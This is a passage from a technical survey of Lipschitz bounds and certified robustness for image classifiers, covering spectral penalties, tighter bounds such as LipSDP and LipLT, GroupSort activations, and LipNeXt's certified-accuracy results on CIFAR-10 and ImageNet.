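The spectral limit also made AlexNet more robust without adversarial training, though by less than adversarial training did. The tests used the same kinds of gradient attack as the training, with at most 15 steps, and did not match the networks for clean accuracy. The results are more convincing evidence of better generalisation under those attacks than of resistance to stronger ones.

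Araujo and colleagues used a more demanding test. They followed evaluation protocols that other researchers had published in 2019 and 2020, with 200 attack steps on the CIFAR datasets and ten restarts for the largest-coordinate attack, and plotted accuracy against the number of steps. Their networks trained against largest-coordinate perturbations, while the penalty limited Euclidean amplification. Adding the penalty to adversarial training changed accuracy by these percentage points:

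| Dataset | Clean images | Changes of up to 0.031 per value | Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −5.6 | +3.1 | +10.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | −3.9 | +1.6 | +4.3 |
| ImageNet | +1.0 | +0.5 | +3.0 |

The perturbations in the Euclidean attacks had length 0.8 on the CIFAR datasets and 3.0 on ImageNet. Robustness improved most against these attacks, as expected from a spectral penalty. On the CIFAR datasets, clean accuracy fell, so adversarial training alone might have achieved the same robustness for the same loss of clean accuracy. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose slightly, so such a trade cannot explain the gain in robustness. However, accuracy under the Euclidean attack on ImageNet was still only 12.9%, up from 9.9%, and the largest-coordinate attack used only 30 steps and five restarts. Testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients would strengthen this evidence.

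Norm control thus makes adversarial training somewhat more effective, mostly against Euclidean perturbations, and the gain is smaller when the baseline is well regularised. The Parseval result on CIFAR-100 suggests that it can also make adversarial training less effective against larger perturbations.

### Whether the kinks matter

None of these experiments separates the effect of non-smoothness from that of the norm. Liang and Huang tested smooth weight decay and non-smooth norm decay, but the two also penalise different norms. Farnia and colleagues compared weight decay with a spectral limit, which changes the norm and also replaces a penalty with a hard cap. Parseval networks use a smooth penalty, so their results don't show the effect of non-smoothness. Amini's non-smooth regularisers did well under attack, but they were used with their own training algorithm.

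Training is another obstacle, because the averaged subgradients in norm decay bring the largest row sums closer together without making them exactly equal. If exact ties improve robustness at all, testing a network trained this way would not reveal it.

A direct test could train three groups of networks using the row-sum norm: one with the exact penalty and proximal steps, one with the exact penalty and subgradients, and one with a smooth approximation of the penalty. All three would need the same architecture, optimiser for the data loss and clean accuracy, and several runs each. Comparing the proximal and subgradient groups would show whether exact structure matters, and comparing the proximal and smooth groups would show whether the non-smooth penalty justifies the added difficulty.

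## What can be certified, and where the layer bound falls short

Attacks give an upper bound on a network's accuracy under the worst perturbation, and certificates give a lower bound. This lower bound is the certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius exceeds a chosen size $\varepsilon$. By the radius formula for Euclidean perturbations, a correctly classified input counts if

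$$M(x)>\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon .$$

Suppose a network with Lipschitz bound $L=2$ correctly classifies five test inputs, with margins 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. Certifying an input at $\varepsilon=0.25$ requires a margin above 0.71. Three of the five meet this requirement, so the certified accuracy is 60%. The other two may also be robust, but this bound cannot prove it. A tighter bound of $L=1$ for the same network would lower the threshold to 0.35 and raise the certified accuracy to 80%.

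The gap between the two limits can be wide. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) reports an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.5%. For perturbations of Euclidean length 36/255, or 0.14, its accuracy was 32.5% under a gradient attack and its certified accuracy was zero. The paper's regularised network had 72.3% accuracy under attack and 64.2% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two numbers. A perturbation of this length is small, enough to change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 of a step each.

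A large margin alone does not make a network robust. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 at a CIFAR-10 image, yet the margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image. Even with a small constant, training has to enlarge the margins, for example with the hinge loss $\max(0,\,\sqrt2L\varepsilon-M(x))$. Of the five inputs above, the two with the smallest margins have losses of 0.51 and 0.21 and the rest have zero loss, so training concentrates on inputs that are not yet certified.

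### How loose the layer product is

The layer product is exact only if some perturbation lines up with the most sensitive direction of each layer in turn and no ReLU unit blocks any of it. In *Lipschitz Certificates for Neural Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, Combettes and Pesquet (2019) measured the effect of misaligned directions on 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs. Without activations, such a network is the single matrix $W_3W_2W_1$. Its norm averaged 37% of the layer product and was 12% in the most extreme case.

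Switching ReLU units off can lower the sensitivity further or raise it. For example, if two units carry $x$ and $-x$ and the next layer adds them, the sum is 0 in the linear network but $|x|$ with ReLU. Combettes and Pesquet took the largest norm over all on/off combinations of the units, and it averaged 45% of the layer product.

Random weights say little about trained networks, where the gap can be much larger. Fazlyab and colleagues compared bounds on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores, averaged over all pairs of classes:

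| Dataset | $\sqrt2$ times the layer product | Layer product for each pair | Improved bound for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,760 | 266 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 140 | 93.5 | 11.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2,057 | 314 | 9.5 |

Handling each pair separately, as in the variant by Tsuzuku and colleagues, already lowers the bound, and the improved bound lowers it by a further factor of 4 to 33. Training had reduced this improved bound, so the gap is probably larger than in other networks. Even the last column contains only upper bounds, so the true constants may be smaller still.

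Computing the exact constant instead is unrealistic. We could check all four on-off combinations for the two-unit example at the beginning, but 50 hidden units have about $10^{15}$ combinations. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Brau and colleagues note that a different problem, deciding whether any perturbation up to a given size changes a ReLU network's answer, is NP-complete.

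### Tighter bounds and their cost

Combettes and Pesquet use the fact that ReLU is half identity and half absolute value:

$$\max(0,x)=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12|x| .$$

The identity half passes a perturbation on unchanged, so the matrices on either side of it multiply directly, and any misalignment between them lowers the bound. Only the other half needs the pessimistic product of norms. For one hidden layer this gives

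$$L\le\tfrac12\|W_2W_1\|+\tfrac12\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\| .$$

In the example with $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ and $W_2=[1\;\;1]$, the two norms are 2.06 and 2.83, so the bound is 2.44. With three weight matrices, splitting both ReLU layers in this way gives the average of four terms:

$$\tfrac14\bigl(\|W_3W_2W_1\|+\|W_3W_2\|\,\|W_1\|+\|W_3\|\,\|W_2W_1\|+\|W_3\|\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\bigr).$$

For $K$ matrices there are $2^{K-1}$ terms, one for each way of cutting the chain into blocks. A recursion gets the same result from $K(K+1)/2$ norms. For twenty layers, that is 210 norms instead of about half a million terms. On the random networks, this bound averaged 67% of the layer product. Searching all on/off combinations of the hidden units gives a tighter bound, at 45%, but the number of combinations doubles with each added unit.

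The search is unnecessary when no weight is negative, because the largest norm then occurs with all units on. The two-unit example has no negative weights, so its bound is $\|W_2W_1\|=2.06$, which is the true constant. For other networks, replacing every weight by its absolute value and taking the norm of the product still gives a valid bound. With one output and perturbations measured by their largest coordinate, this bound is the path norm.

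LipSDP, a method from 2019, instead solves a semidefinite program like the one in the ADMM training of Pauli and colleagues. Suppose a perturbation $r$ changes the input of hidden unit $i$ by $e_i$ and its output by $d_i$. ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change, so $d_i(e_i-d_i)\ge0$. LipSDP gives each of these inequalities a non-negative weight $t_i$ and looks for the smallest $\rho$ for which

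$$\|W_2d\|^2+2\sum_i t_i\,d_i(e_i-d_i)\;\le\;\rho\,\|r\|^2\qquad\text{with } e=W_1r$$

holds for every $r$ and every $d$. The sum cannot be negative for a real ReLU layer, so $\|W_2d\|^2\le\rho\|r\|^2$, and $\sqrt\rho$ bounds the Lipschitz constant. For the two-unit example, the weights $t=(1.0625,\,17)$ give $\rho=4.25$, and the bound is again exactly 2.06. As with the ADMM training, the semidefinite program rules out large networks, so Fazlyab and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on LipSDP, looked for a cheaper bound.

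Their replacement, LipLT, separates out the linear half of each ReLU, as Combettes and Pesquet do, and extends the idea to skip connections. For a block $Hx+G\max(0,Wx)$, the bound is

$$\|H+\tfrac12GW\|+\tfrac12\|G\|\,\|W\| .$$

The block $x-2\max(0,x)$ equals $-|x|$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The usual rule for skip connections gives a bound of $1+2=3$. LipLT gives $|1-1|+\tfrac12\cdot2=1$ because it accounts for the branch partly cancelling its input. In a ReLU network without skip connections, LipLT's recursion gives the same value as Combettes and Pesquet's average. The number of norms to compute grows with the square of the depth, but a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel, so the time grows linearly with depth.

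### Training on the certified radius

With a bound that is cheap enough to recompute during training, Fazlyab and colleagues could regularise the certified radius itself. For an input of class $c$, their radius is

$$R(x)=\min_{j\ne c}\frac{F_c(x)-F_j(x)}{L_{cj}},$$

where $L_{cj}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores of classes $c$ and $j$. They replace the minimum by a log-sum-exp function, which makes the radius too small by at most $\log(C-1)/t$ for $C$ classes. With ten classes, keeping this error below 0.01 takes $t\approx220$. The training loss is cross-entropy plus a term that falls as the radius of a correctly classified input grows.

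The smoothing removes the kinks where two rival classes are equally close. But the bounds $L_{cj}$ contain spectral norms, so the regulariser still has kinks where the largest singular value is tied, even though the paper describes it as differentiable.

The table compares the method with GloRo, which trains with the layer product, and with a method that computes bounds valid only near each training input. All values are percentages. The perturbations have length 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for the other datasets.

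| Dataset | Method | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GloRo | 92.9 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| MNIST | local bounds | 96.3 | 78.2 | 55.8 |
| MNIST | LipLT | 96.3 | 88.0 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | local bounds, sorting activation | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipLT | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 |
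| Tiny-ImageNet | local bounds, sorting activation | 36.9 | 33.3 | 23.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipLT | 24.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 |

The gain on MNIST is clear, since clean accuracy is the same as with local bounds. On CIFAR-10, the method certifies more images but loses some clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, it does worse than both alternatives on every measure, although the paper calls the result on par with the state of the art. The method also needs a bound for each pair of classes, which Fazlyab and colleagues list as a limitation; ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs.

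### Do layer limits restrict ReLU networks too much?

Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that limiting every layer's norm restricts ReLU networks far more than limiting the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, $|x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. Both weight matrices then have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the layer norms is 2. No ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute $|x|$ with a smaller product.

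Adding layers cannot bring the product of the layer norms down to 1. Suppose every layer has a norm of at most 1 and the output's slope is 1 or $-1$ everywhere. The first layer must preserve the length of every change in $x$. A ReLU unit that is off would lose its share of that length, so every unit that depends on $x$ must stay on, and the layer is linear in $x$. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the network's graph is a straight line and the network cannot equal $|x|$.

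This restriction makes certificates smaller. A certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the score falls at the full permitted rate all the way there. If the bound is 1 but the score falls at a rate of 0.5, the certificate covers only half the distance.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse replied in 2019 with GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so a small change passes through at full length. With groups of two, $|x|$ needs just

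$$x\;\mapsto\;\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(x,\,-x)\;\mapsto\;\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(|x|,\,-|x|)\;\mapsto\;|x| .$$

The middle step sorts the pair, and the last step subtracts the second value from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$. Both weight matrices have norm 1, so the layer product is exact. Anil and colleagues proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate every single-output Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the largest-coordinate norm and does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm.

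Sorting activations also help in practice. When the method with local bounds in the table above switched from a form of ReLU to sorting pairs, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 54.3% to 60.7%. LipLT reached 64.2% with ordinary ReLU, so a tighter bound can also get around the restriction.

The two remedies do not combine well. Sorting has no identity part to separate out, so Combettes and Pesquet's average reduces to the layer product. This does not matter if the weight matrices are square and orthogonal, because small changes then keep their length through every layer and the layer product of 1 is already exact.

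The restriction comes from using ReLU in a plain stack of layers with a separate Lipschitz limit on each, not from ReLU itself. The residual block $x-2\max(0,x)$ computes $-|x|$ with Lipschitz constant 1, and Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate every single-output function with that constant.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this kind of network to two billion parameters. All its weight matrices are orthogonal, and the optimiser keeps them orthogonal by multiplying each one by $\exp(A)$, where $A^\top=-A$. Large networks train with small learning rates, so $A$ is usually small. When its Frobenius norm is below 0.05, the optimiser approximates the exponential by $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$, because computing it exactly would be slow.

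This approximation never shortens a vector and can lengthen one by a factor of at most 1.0000002, so the errors add up. A singular value decomposition therefore resets all singular values to 1 after each pass through the data.

An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels at one position of an image but does not connect different positions. Convolutions normally connect them, but Hu and colleagues prove that, on an image that wraps around at its edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all lengths only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Averaging two neighbouring pixels, for example, does not preserve all lengths, because it leaves a constant image unchanged but erases alternating stripes. Each LipNeXt block therefore multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel, and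 undoes the multiplication. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes absolute values of three quarters of the channels, which also preserves the length of small changes.

Certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
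| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Lip-reg | 83 million | yes | 86.7 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| BRO | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

BRONet uses BRO layers, which are orthogonal convolutions built from reflections. LipNeXt is slightly better than a BRONet of the same size, with the largest gain at the largest perturbations. When trained without generated images, the larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger perturbation sizes. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

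On ImageNet they trained separate networks for perturbations of length 36/255 and 1:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | 36/255: clean, certified | 1: clean, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6, 35.0 | 18.8, 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3, 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3, 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9, 40.3 | 40.2, 21.1 |
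| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0, 41.2 | 41.0, 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues claim improvements of 3 points at the smaller size and 8 at the larger. The 8-point gain is a substantial advance, but the 3-point gain holds only against networks trained without generated images. BRONet trained with such images comes within half a point of their result at the smaller size, with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

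Certified accuracy kept rising with scale. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% for perturbations of length up to 1. Quadrupling the depth at a width of 2,048 channels raised it by only 0.6 points.

Randomised smoothing, an alternative often tested on perturbations of length 1, adds noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. It works with any classifier, but it needs thousands of forward passes per image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs one forward pass.

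### What this means for penalties

LipNeXt, AOL and BRONet build the Lipschitz bound into their layers instead of using a non-smooth penalty, so the loss only has to enlarge the margins. High certified accuracy therefore does not require minimising a non-smooth regulariser.

The structure such a regulariser can favour does seem to matter. In an orthogonal matrix, all singular values equal 1, which is where a non-smooth version of the Parseval penalty has its kink. Hu and colleagues report that several kinds of layer that only limit the norm, including AOL, end up nearly orthogonal after training for certified accuracy. An optimiser that stays on the set of orthogonal matrices maintains this structure from the start and avoids the kink.

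Penalties perform nearly as well at moderate size. The Lip-reg row in the CIFAR-10 table appears to refer to LiResNet's method, which estimates each block's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and penalises the product. Its certified accuracy is within 0.4 points of BRO's at every size. On CIFAR-100 at 108/255, it reaches 27.6%, compared with 27.2% for BRO.

The penalty is a disadvantage when scaling up. Hu and colleagues found that LiResNet sometimes overflowed on ImageNet in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that speeds up training, so they had to use 32-bit numbers. A pass through the data took 5.3 minutes for LiResNet with 51 million parameters and 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with a billion.

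### Open problems

More training data improves certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. The theoretical approximation results also cover only networks with a single output, while a classifier has one score per class.

Whether the computed certificates are correct is also an open problem, because the theorems assume exact arithmetic but programs round their numbers. Brau and colleagues describe exploitable errors found in a formal check of GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded on nearly all of them. They raise a similar concern about LipNeXt, whose Lipschitz constant of 1 depends on both the certification step and the low-precision arithmetic used throughout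 training.
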